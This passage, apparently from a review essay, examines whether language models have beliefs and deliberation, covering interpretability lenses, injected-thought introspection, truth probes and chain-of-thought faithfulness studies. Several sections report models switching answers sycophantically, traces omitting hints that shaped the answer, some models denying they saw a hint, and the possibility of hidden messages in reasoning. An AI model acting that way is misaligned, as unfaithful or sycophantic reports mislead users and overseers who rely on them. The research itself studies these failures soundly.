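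Some of those signs come from tests of capacity and ignition. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point. To test ignition, the researchers gave the model a blend of the starting vectors for two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while the middle layers settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache had said in the first draft of their commentary that ignition still needed testing, and they welcomed these results. Hoel thinks the results show only that a model commits to an interpretation.

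Hoel also doubts that the J-space occupies a distinct band of layers. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the upper boundary partly after the fact. Hoel cites an outside analysis of open models that found no sharp division into three bands, though it was not an exact replication. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. These doubts weaken the comparison with a brain's workspace. They matter less for the deliberation criterion, which requires a state to be available but not in any particular layers.

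### Concepts without a token

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can identify only concepts that are single tokens. It can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly overcame this by building vectors for about 12,700 common words from passages that lead up to each one. Using these vectors to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

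This limitation makes the lens's negative results weaker than its positive ones. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the J-space only approximates the states available to the model, which might include separate states for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. A concept could be missing from the readout and still be available for reasoning, so the absence of numbers during line-breaking doesn't prove by itself that they are unavailable. The swap doesn't prove it either, because it also uses the vectors for number tokens.

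The readout also lists concepts without showing how they are related. Stich's test concerns beliefs with complete contents, such as "the passage is in Spanish", but the lens shows only "Spanish". A reader can easily supply the rest when there is one passage in one language. If a Spanish narrator quoted a French cook, both languages might appear, and the list would not show who spoke which. If the model's answers show that it keeps track of this, then the J-space as researchers now measure it contains only part of the representation.

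### Deliberation in a single pass

The experiments mostly concern processing before the model writes its next token. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace* (izaktait), a blogger argues that this processing involves no workspace, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a pass. Dehaene and Naccache also regard the lack of sustained, self-driven activity as a key difference from the brain.

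Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers can perform some of the functions of loops in a brain. In the sequence 21, 42, 49, for example, each number appears in a later layer than the one before. But the number of layers is fixed, so a model can continue beyond the top layer only by writing a token and running again, whereas a person can keep thinking about a problem.

Whether this counts against deliberation depends on how much deliberation involves. A few steps in one direction can be enough for Stich's two features, access and integration. Weighing alternatives, finding a mistake and starting again would take more, and the swap experiments do not test for these. They also do not show that the model meets Boghossian's taking condition. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" shows that the answer depends on the animal, but not that the model takes the animal to support the answer.

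### Reporting an injected thought

People can say that it is raining, and they can also say that they were just thinking about rain. The second kind of report is about one's own mental state and requires introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for it:

- The model's description of its internal state must be accurate.
- The description must depend on that state, so that it would change if the state did.
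- The influence must be internal, so the model cannot simply infer its state from what it has already written.
- The model must first register that it is in the state, and not merely turn an impulse to say a word into that word.

Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed any. Each injection added a concept's vector to the residual stream. Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice one.

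The vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that its reports did not come from a general tendency to say yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept. When it was allowed to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Lindsey regards these results as indirect evidence for the fourth condition, because the experiments did not identify the state in which the model registers its own thought.

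Most trials failed. In one, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The concept had affected the model's words, but the model had not reported it. Similarly, a blindsight patient can correctly guess what is there without knowing it.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with J-lens vectors, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. This success rate is not comparable to the one from the original experiment, because the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and the model only had to say what the thought was. The J-space components of ordinary concept vectors worked nearly as well as the J-lens vectors, while the rest of each concept vector produced few correct reports even at much greater strength. When the researchers disabled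 the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best relay J-space contents between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%.

The two studies suggest that a model can often report the content of a state without reliably noticing that it is in that state. The deliberation criterion requires only the ability to report the content. A model that answers "Spanish" is reporting a fact about the passage, just as a person who says "it's raining" is talking about the weather. A 20% success rate at noticing injected thoughts is therefore weak evidence that models lack access to ordinary contents, but a good reason to distrust what they say about their own thinking.

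## Whether truth-tracking states are beliefs

The J-space reveals single concepts, such as "Spanish", but a belief has content that is true or false. To find something closer to belief, researchers have looked for activations that differ between true and false sentences. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true and uses that mark when it writes, it has a state that does at least part of what a belief does.

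### Building a truth probe

A truth probe reads a model's activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that a sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, followed a method from Azaria and Mitchell (2023):

1. Collect sentences whose truth is settled, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
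2. Feed each sentence to the model and record the activation at its last word, in a late layer. Attention only carries information forward, so earlier positions cannot reflect the whole sentence.
3. Train the probe to output numbers near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones.
4. Test the probe on a subject that was not in the training set, such as scientific facts.

On Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of sentences correctly, depending on the subject and the layer. For scientific facts, the figure was 81–83%.

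Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. They added the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training set, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy rose only to 53–60%. The probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

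They also tried a method from Burns and colleagues (2022) that doesn't need anyone to label the sentences as true or false. It trains a probe *p* on pairs consisting of a sentence *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, to minimize

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe if its two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second term keeps it from giving every sentence a probability of 0.5. One probe achieved a very low penalty by learning to detect the word "not". It gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, whether or not they were true. Accuracy with this method was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

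### Later tests of negation

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that such failures came from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes generalized to the negations for none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 3.1 8B and all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model tested.

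Bao and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. They counted anything above 0.5 as a success, so "all six" means only that the probes beat chance on every topic.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. From the middle layers onward, the probes worked well on both kinds of sentence.

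A probe can get every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong if it reads *t* × *s*, where *t* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *s* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but its *t* × *s* is −1, the same as for "Paris is in Australia". The early layers may register only that Paris and Australia don't go together, before the model has processed the "not". Consistent with this, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with 10% for a direction that doesn't flip. The two were level at layer 12, after which the direction that doesn't flip accounted for more.

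So truth probes no longer generally fail on negation. It is less clear why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed. They read late layers, where the results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest they should have succeeded, so the limited ability of the older model, LLaMA 30B, is the likelier explanation. But neither of the later studies tested that model.

Poulis and colleagues also found new failures. One task used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these sentences, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried information about whether the longer sentences were true, but the probe trained on short lists failed to detect it. Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction nearly perpendicular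 to the direction found without the question. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Four standards for belief

A probe's success does not establish that it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein followed up their experiments with *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes four standards that a representation can each meet to varying degrees. The better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

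- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a sentence and its negation should get opposite values, and a rephrased sentence should get the same value as the original. The representation should also cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding the representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
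- Use: the model should rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. They also need a starting assumption for interpreting a model. If we were trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would begin by assuming that she was right about whether it was raining, not about monetary policy. But on settled questions, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, so an accurate probe might have found one of these instead.

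We can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but we know it is one or the other. However, a consistent work of fiction is as coherent as the facts, so coherence alone doesn't identify truth either.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the state. Interventions on grammatical number are simpler because we know which verb form to expect. With beliefs, the effect also depends on the model's aims, since an honest model and a deceptive one could rely on the same true belief and write opposite things.

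### A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.8 to "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.7, so they fail the coherence standard. We can tell this without knowing whether Canberra is the capital.

The two numbers also score poorly on accuracy. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classifies both sentences as true and gets one wrong. The average squared error is (0.1² + 0.8²)/2, or 0.325, whereas answering 0.5 to everything would give 0.25. Accuracy concerns a whole set of questions, so one pair isn't enough to show a failure, but a probe that did the same on every pair would be right only half the time. The two numbers don't measure uniformity, which requires tests on other subjects, or use, which requires interventions.

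But the incoherence may come from the probe. Suppose that in every pair of a sentence and its negation, the true one gets 0.9 and the false one gets 0.8, whichever contains "not". The activations would then separate truth from falsehood completely, since a cutoff of 0.85 would classify every sentence correctly and the AUROC would be 1. Rescaling the probe's output would remove the incoherence. If instead the affirmative sentence always gets 0.9 and the negated one 0.8, the probe has only detected negation. A study of truth probes should therefore report both how well they rank true sentences above false ones and whether the probabilities they give a sentence and its negation sum to 1.

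Levinstein and Herrmann give a more general reason not to treat a probe's numbers as the model's own confidence. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the forecasts are not his opinions. Coherent numbers can also fail to reflect the model's confidence. In the method of Burns and colleagues, a probe that assigns 0.6 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation incurs a penalty of 0.16, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 incurs 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however confident the model is.

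Perfect coherence is too strict a requirement for belief, because people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations, and recommends measuring how far they depart from the formal theory.

### One truth direction or many?

An internal state can meet the criterion of uniformity without meeting the criterion of use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. In these cases, the model answered a science question one way, then switched to the user's answer after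 the user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics.

A probe trained on all these kinds of case together did well on each of them, so one direction separates truth from falsehood quite generally. Ying and colleagues then tested whether such directions affect answers in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On average, steering along domain-specific directions slightly raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered it. The changes were only a few percent and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Still, the general direction, which best meets the uniformity standard, did worse on the use standard than most of the specific ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones play a causal role in the model.

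The probe's failure on sycophancy is weaker evidence against uniformity than it looks. A student who gives up an answer because a mathematician disagrees is not lying. If the model likewise came to treat the user's answer as true, a probe that detects belief should not report a lie. The experiment measured the model's original answer before the user spoke, so it cannot rule out such a change.

### What Stich's two marks would add

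Stich's two marks of belief are access and inferential integration, and neither requires accuracy, coherence or uniformity. A person whose beliefs are mostly false and sometimes contradict one another still has beliefs, as long as the person can report them and reason from them. The brain could also store beliefs about cities in a different format from beliefs about numbers, and both would still be beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is a practical requirement, which makes beliefs easier for researchers to find.

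Their four standards deliberately leave out whether a model can report the state, because they look inside models partly to check whether what the models write can be trusted. A state could therefore meet all four standards and still be unavailable when someone asks the model about it.

The standards also mostly leave out integration. Suppose a model's activations mark *p*, "if *p*, then *q*" and *q* as true. The three marks are coherent, but the model may have computed each one separately. Integration requires the marks on *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" to help produce the mark on *q*. Researchers could test this by changing the mark on *p* to "false" and checking whether the mark on *q* changes. The use standard would cover this test only if "a role appropriate for belief" includes inference as well as effects on what the model writes.

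### From representations to beliefs

Some critics think that no test could find beliefs in a language model, because all it does is predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about which companies will do well. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text, though whether it does is an empirical question.

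In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that models have internal representations, but less sure that they have beliefs. On the representational theory of belief, a system believes *p* if it has an internal state that represents *p* and plays the right causal role. That role normally involves desires. For example, believing that there is beer in the fridge makes someone go to the fridge only if they want beer. So they ask whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

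Philosophers have recently debated a stronger position called representationalist folk mentalism. It holds that having a belief or desire means having an internal representation with the right content, and that language models have such states, or at least robust precursors of them. Critics reply that researchers using probes and interventions have not yet found the required kind of representation in the best models. They consider the view premature rather than refuted, and see the missing evidence as something for future research to look for.

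A truth probe may give the same reading for "Paris is in France" as for "copper conducts electricity", so a truth direction cannot by itself be the belief that Paris is in France. Something else in the activations has to supply the content. A person believes that Paris is in France even while thinking about something else, whereas the probe detects at most a judgment about a sentence that the experimenter has just given the model. Such a judgment could reasonably count as a precursor of belief, so the critics' case is much stronger against the claim that models have beliefs than against the claim that they have precursors of belief.

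David Chalmers proposes a broader category, generalized propositional attitudes. These states relate a system to a proposition and function somewhat like beliefs or desires, but they need not meet every condition for human belief, such as a link to consciousness. With this category, researchers could ask which propositions a model treats as true without first agreeing on what belief is. They would still have to decide how similar the function must be, and the four standards are one way to measure that similarity.

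### Do current methods measure confidence?

Many researchers report not only what a model believes but how confident it is, for example that it is 80% sure of an answer. Philosophers call such degrees of confidence credences. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that we should take these reports literally, as claims about a model's mental states, which means that the reports could be false. They think it plausible that models have credences, but doubt that current methods measure them. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also discusses the literal reading.

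Researchers mostly measure a model's confidence in three ways. They ask the model for a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read off the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. A stated number might imitate how people talk about confidence, and repeated answers can agree because the model has a fixed habit. The probability of a token also depends on wording, so a model that is certain about Australia's capital may still give "Canberra" a low probability because it is about to write "The capital is".

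Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether a single degree of belief can account for many different responses. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then fitted a hidden number *z* to each case, between 0 and 1, such that

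logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and *α* and a positive *β* are fixed for each prompt. The formula is restrictive on purpose. A higher *z* must always make "yes" more likely, so the number cannot simply encode whatever the model happened to do.

With the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer *z* from the answers to the probability questions and use it to predict the decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the answers. The predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they gave inconsistent answers when the same choice was worded differently, for instance as a bet at 2 to 1 or as an instruction to say yes above a probability of one third. These inconsistencies largely disappeared in the most capable models.

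The results partly answer Keeling and Street's doubts. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other responses combined. So, at least on questions with two possible answers, the stated number tracked something that also guided decisions and was not mere imitation.

### Belief without inner representations

Smolin and Wilder did not look inside the models, and they take no position on whether *z* corresponds to any internal state. Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it. Eric Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that belief depends on surface patterns, especially in behavior, rather than on deep facts about cognitive or neural architecture. If only behavior matters, language models may already have beliefs or may soon have them. Whether they have beliefs is harder to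 settle if belief also requires consciousness, so he suggests writing "belief*" for a state that is like belief in every other way.

Cappelen and Dever argue for the stronger conclusion that language models have beliefs. They start from the observation that models answer questions and make suggestions, which they defend as literally true. They then argue that such abilities are linked to others, since answering a question normally involves knowledge, and knowledge involves belief. In their view, facts about how a network computes its output do not undermine the observation, any more than facts about neurons show that people never answer questions.

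Other recent work also prioritizes behavior. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes belief as a "shallow" concept, one that depends little on a system's architecture. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for finding beliefs inside models are too fragile, and that interpretability research should be grounded in behavior. The truth direction changes between layers and prompts, which supports their claim that these methods are fragile.

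Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations, since people understood one another's beliefs long before brain scans. They look inside models because, in 2024, they thought models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that reason. But predictable behavior may be too weak a test for belief. A kidney-risk calculator that computes one number and bases all its recommendations on it would fit the formula perfectly, yet few people would say it believes anything. A superficialist can reply that the calculator does this for only one question, while the best models do it for many. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, a formula fitted to two of the areas also predicted decisions in the third.

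Views based on behavior also have trouble with a consistent liar. If a model says a bridge is safe but refuses to route trucks over it, its behavior reveals the lie. But if it acts in every test as though the bridge were safe, only its activations could reveal a lie. A strict superficialist would have to say either that the model believes the bridge is safe or that it would behave differently in some situation nobody has tried. A reliable truth probe would therefore be useful for detecting lies even if belief did not require an inner representation.

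It can also be unclear whether a belief inferred from behavior belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Each model's weights stayed the same, so if these probabilities reflect beliefs, some of those beliefs belong to a particular conversation and depend on what the model has already written in it.

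## Written chains of thought

A model's written reasoning can change what it concludes, so the text may contain representations too. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a chain of thought, also called a trace, before they answer. Asked for 17 × 24, such a model might write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 340 + 68 = 408. Whether these steps represent anything for the model depends on what it does with them, even though they look like deliberation.

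### Output that the model reads back

Whether a written step is a state of the system depends on what counts as the system. Each step is output, but the model also uses it as input when it computes later tokens. The trace is therefore a state of the whole process that turns a question into an answer, though it lies outside any single pass through the layers. Treating the whole process as the system is more useful for explaining how the model reached 408, because that took many passes.

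A person doing the multiplication in a notebook writes down 340, works out 68, then looks back at the 340 to add the two. Millière and Buckner point out that what a person writes at one step is a key part of the input to the next, and that this need not be true of a model. The model can still attend to the question, so it could work out 17 × 20 again instead of reading the 340. In another respect, a model depends on its text more than a person who might remember the 340 after losing the notebook, because the model carries nothing from one pass to the next except the text and the activations computed from it.

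Language agents keep their notes for much longer. A language agent is a language model inside a program that stores observations, plans and goals as sentences and feeds them back to the model. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a "memory stream" of sentences about what it has observed. The language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into the stream. One agent, which began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

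Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the best candidate for an agent's belief that *P* is a sentence in its memory stream with *P* as its content. Such a sentence can combine with others in planning, and the agent can easily report it, so it has something like the access and integration that Stich requires of beliefs. But it has these properties only because of how the program and the model process it, so a sentence that the program could never retrieve would not be a belief.

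In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tested whether text of this kind controls what a model does. The model had to choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B or a veto, using fields of text that recorded reasons, memories and constraints. With every field present, Qwen2.5-32B chose the expected action 99.8% of the time. When Jia removed only the field that should have decided the choice, accuracy fell to 3.7%. Jia draws no conclusion about psychological states, the choices were simple, and in a related test the deciding field contained the code for the right action. Still, the result is clear evidence that a model can depend on the content of a particular piece of stored text.

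### What the words mean and what they do

The words in a trace have a meaning in English whether or not the model uses them. Philosophers call this meaning derived if it comes from the people whose language the model learned. Millière and Buckner describe several accounts of how a model's words could get meaning this way. On Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers to a thing through a chain of uses that goes back to when people first gave the thing that name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) regard models as a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from human writing.

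New names are harder to explain. A model can name something it has just made, such as part of a picture drawn in text characters, and no chain of earlier uses connects the name to that thing. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if attributing intentions to models gives the most tractable explanation of their behavior, then models can intend to refer.

The derived meaning of "340" is what it means to a reader, and it doesn't determine whether or how the model uses it. A student who copies a proof from the board writes sentences that mean the same as the teacher's, but may not use them to reach any conclusion. Similarly, the model might go on to add 340 to another number, or it might have written "340" only because people usually write something like that at this point in a calculation.

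### Changing 340 to 350

One way to test whether a model uses the steps it writes is to change "17 × 20 = 340" to "17 × 20 = 350", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. Otherwise, the model might copy the original answer, 408. If the model uses the edited number, it should calculate 350 + 68 = 418.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two extremes for such a test. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the model's answer depends only on the written step, so it changes to 418. In perfect skip-step reasoning, the answer depends only on the question, so it is still 408. Without the edit, both kinds of model can write the same correct trace, so a trace in which every step follows from the last is not evidence that the model used the steps.

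The edit can have four outcomes:

- **418.** The model used the content of the edited step. This is good evidence that it can read and use such steps, but not proof that it relied on the original 340. It may have known the total already and deferred to the text only when the two disagreed.
- **408, after a remark such as "wait, 17 × 20 is 340".** The content of the step made a difference here as well, because the model found the mistake in it. This is closer to deliberation than copying the error forward.
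- **408, with no remark.** The model recomputed silently. It may never have needed the written step, or it may have used the 340 originally and recalculated it only after the edit. The "two-wire" network behaves similarly, since ablating one unit has no effect on the verb while the other unit still works.
- **Some other number, such as 412.** The edit disturbed the calculation, but not in the way its content predicts.

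Silent recomputation is a realistic possibility because models can hold unwritten intermediate results in the J-space.

### Editing steps in practice

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used several tests that researchers still rely on. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased steps or replaced them with meaningless filler, and checked whether the answer changed. They used the paraphrases to test whether the model had encoded a hidden message in its exact wording. On most tasks, the more of the trace they reworded, the more often the model reached its original answer, as we would expect if the useful part of the trace was its ordinary content. If the wording had carried a hidden message, rewording the first half of a trace would have destroyed it, and the model would have had to start its reasoning again.

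Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran an experiment much like the one with 340. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, numerical mistakes led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The size of the mistake hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had about as much effect as doubling it and adding 3. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with wrong answers in about 12% of cases on the easy problems and 78% on the hard ones.

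The same model can therefore use its written steps on one problem but not on another. A capable model would probably still answer 408 after the edit, because 17 × 24 is easy for it. That result would be little evidence of whether the model uses its steps on problems that are hard for it.

Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Mistakes led to wrong answers in 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, slightly more often than with Gemma. On a broad set of hard reasoning tasks, the figure was 16.8%, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama. They suggest that its training made it more likely to check its work, but they could not clearly distinguish correction from silent recomputation. Among answers that the edit did not change, the share that an AI judge classed as silent recomputation ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.

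Their test mostly classifies an edit by whether the final answer is wrong, so 412 could count as well as 418. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, counted only the exact answer the edit predicts. They invented facts about made-up words, in the form "The *r* of *X* is *Y*", and asked Qwen3-4B to follow a chain of two to six of them, writing down each result. When they changed a written result in the text, the answer changed to the predicted word 88.2% of the time. They then left the text unchanged and, at the position of the written step, patched in activations from a run with a different result. This produced the predicted word in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position.

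Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its steps. But the lower figure from patching may partly reflect an incomplete intervention. They patched one layer at a time, so information about the original word could still reach later tokens from the layers below. Either way, the results are strong evidence that this model used the content of most of its steps. The facts were made up, so the model could not have learned them in training and had little else to rely on.

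In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, patching produced the predicted answer less often as the chains grew longer, falling from 68.4% of cases with two facts to 29.7% with six. This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more on harder problems. Different scoring may explain part of the conflict, because a struggling model that gives an unrelated wrong answer counts as relying on the step in one study but not in the other.

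Researchers who edit one step can also underestimate its importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea after researchers remove it, so the study also measures what happens when the idea never reappears in the trace. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the effect of individual sentences by having a model rewrite the rest of the trace without them. In two small reasoning models, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation. In the multiplication example, deciding to split 24 into 20 and 4 might matter more than calculating 340.

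### Content, computation and afterthoughts

A trace can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the trace's content, because each extra token gives the model another pass to process the question. A trace can also fail to help if the model has already reached an answer and writes the steps because people expect them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) similarly distinguishes steps whose computation contributes to the answer from steps that the model writes while the answer depends on earlier context.

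The table shows the results we expect for 17 × 24 in the pure cases, assuming a model that needs its steps cannot find the answer without them.

| Test | Steps used for their content | Steps that only add computation | Steps written after the answer is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 340 to 350 | 418 | 408 | 408 |
| Replace the steps with equally many filler tokens | Unreliable | 408 | 408 |
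| Ask for the answer with no steps | Unreliable | Unreliable | 408 |

Separating all three cases takes two tests. Changing the number or using filler identifies the steps used for their content, and asking for the answer with no steps distinguishes the other two cases. The number of filler tokens matters because replacing a whole trace with a single "..." removes both its content and the extra computation, so either could explain a changed answer.

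Filler tokens can help only with some kinds of problem, because they are the same whatever the model has computed and so cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of calculations than its layers allow. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps enables models to solve inherently serial problems that they cannot solve in a single pass. To solve these problems, the written tokens must be carrying results forward, though not necessarily in a form that an English reader would understand.

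### Reasons that the trace leaves out

Other experiments tested whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as worked examples whose answers all had the same letter. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledged the hints they had used, and Jia and Mu report that the rate was often below 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes some cases in which models used a hint but wrote that they hadn't seen any.

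Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the experiment with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. They then asked whether these silent traces still helped to change the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given the question *x* and the trace *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the trace that the model wrote in response to it. On average over the questions,

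direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the probability of the professor's answer is normally 10%. It rises to 30% if we add the hint but keep the trace written without it, and to 40% if we remove the hint but keep the trace written with it. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions. They also found one in some tests of larger models, including the reasoning model Qwen3-32B.

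The AI judge found only 31% of the mentions of the hint, so some of the "silent" traces may have mentioned it. Repeating two of the other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words did not change the conclusions.

A trace can therefore leave out a reason and still contribute to the conclusion. For example, a hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument for answer A without mentioning the hint, and the argument then makes the model more likely to choose A. The model uses the content of the steps, but a reader would be misled about why it wrote them. The omission is a serious problem for anyone who treats the trace as a report of the model's reasons, but it is not evidence that the steps represent nothing.

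Zaman and Srivastava suggest that many of the omissions occur because traces are incomplete summaries. When they sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time, and a user who read one trace from such a model would usually see no mention of the professor.

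### Unlearning a step

Editing the text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can often restore what the researcher changed. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the weights instead. They took a step the model had written, such as a fact about science, and trained the model to give that step's content words a lower probability. They then asked the original question again and had the model answer without writing any steps.

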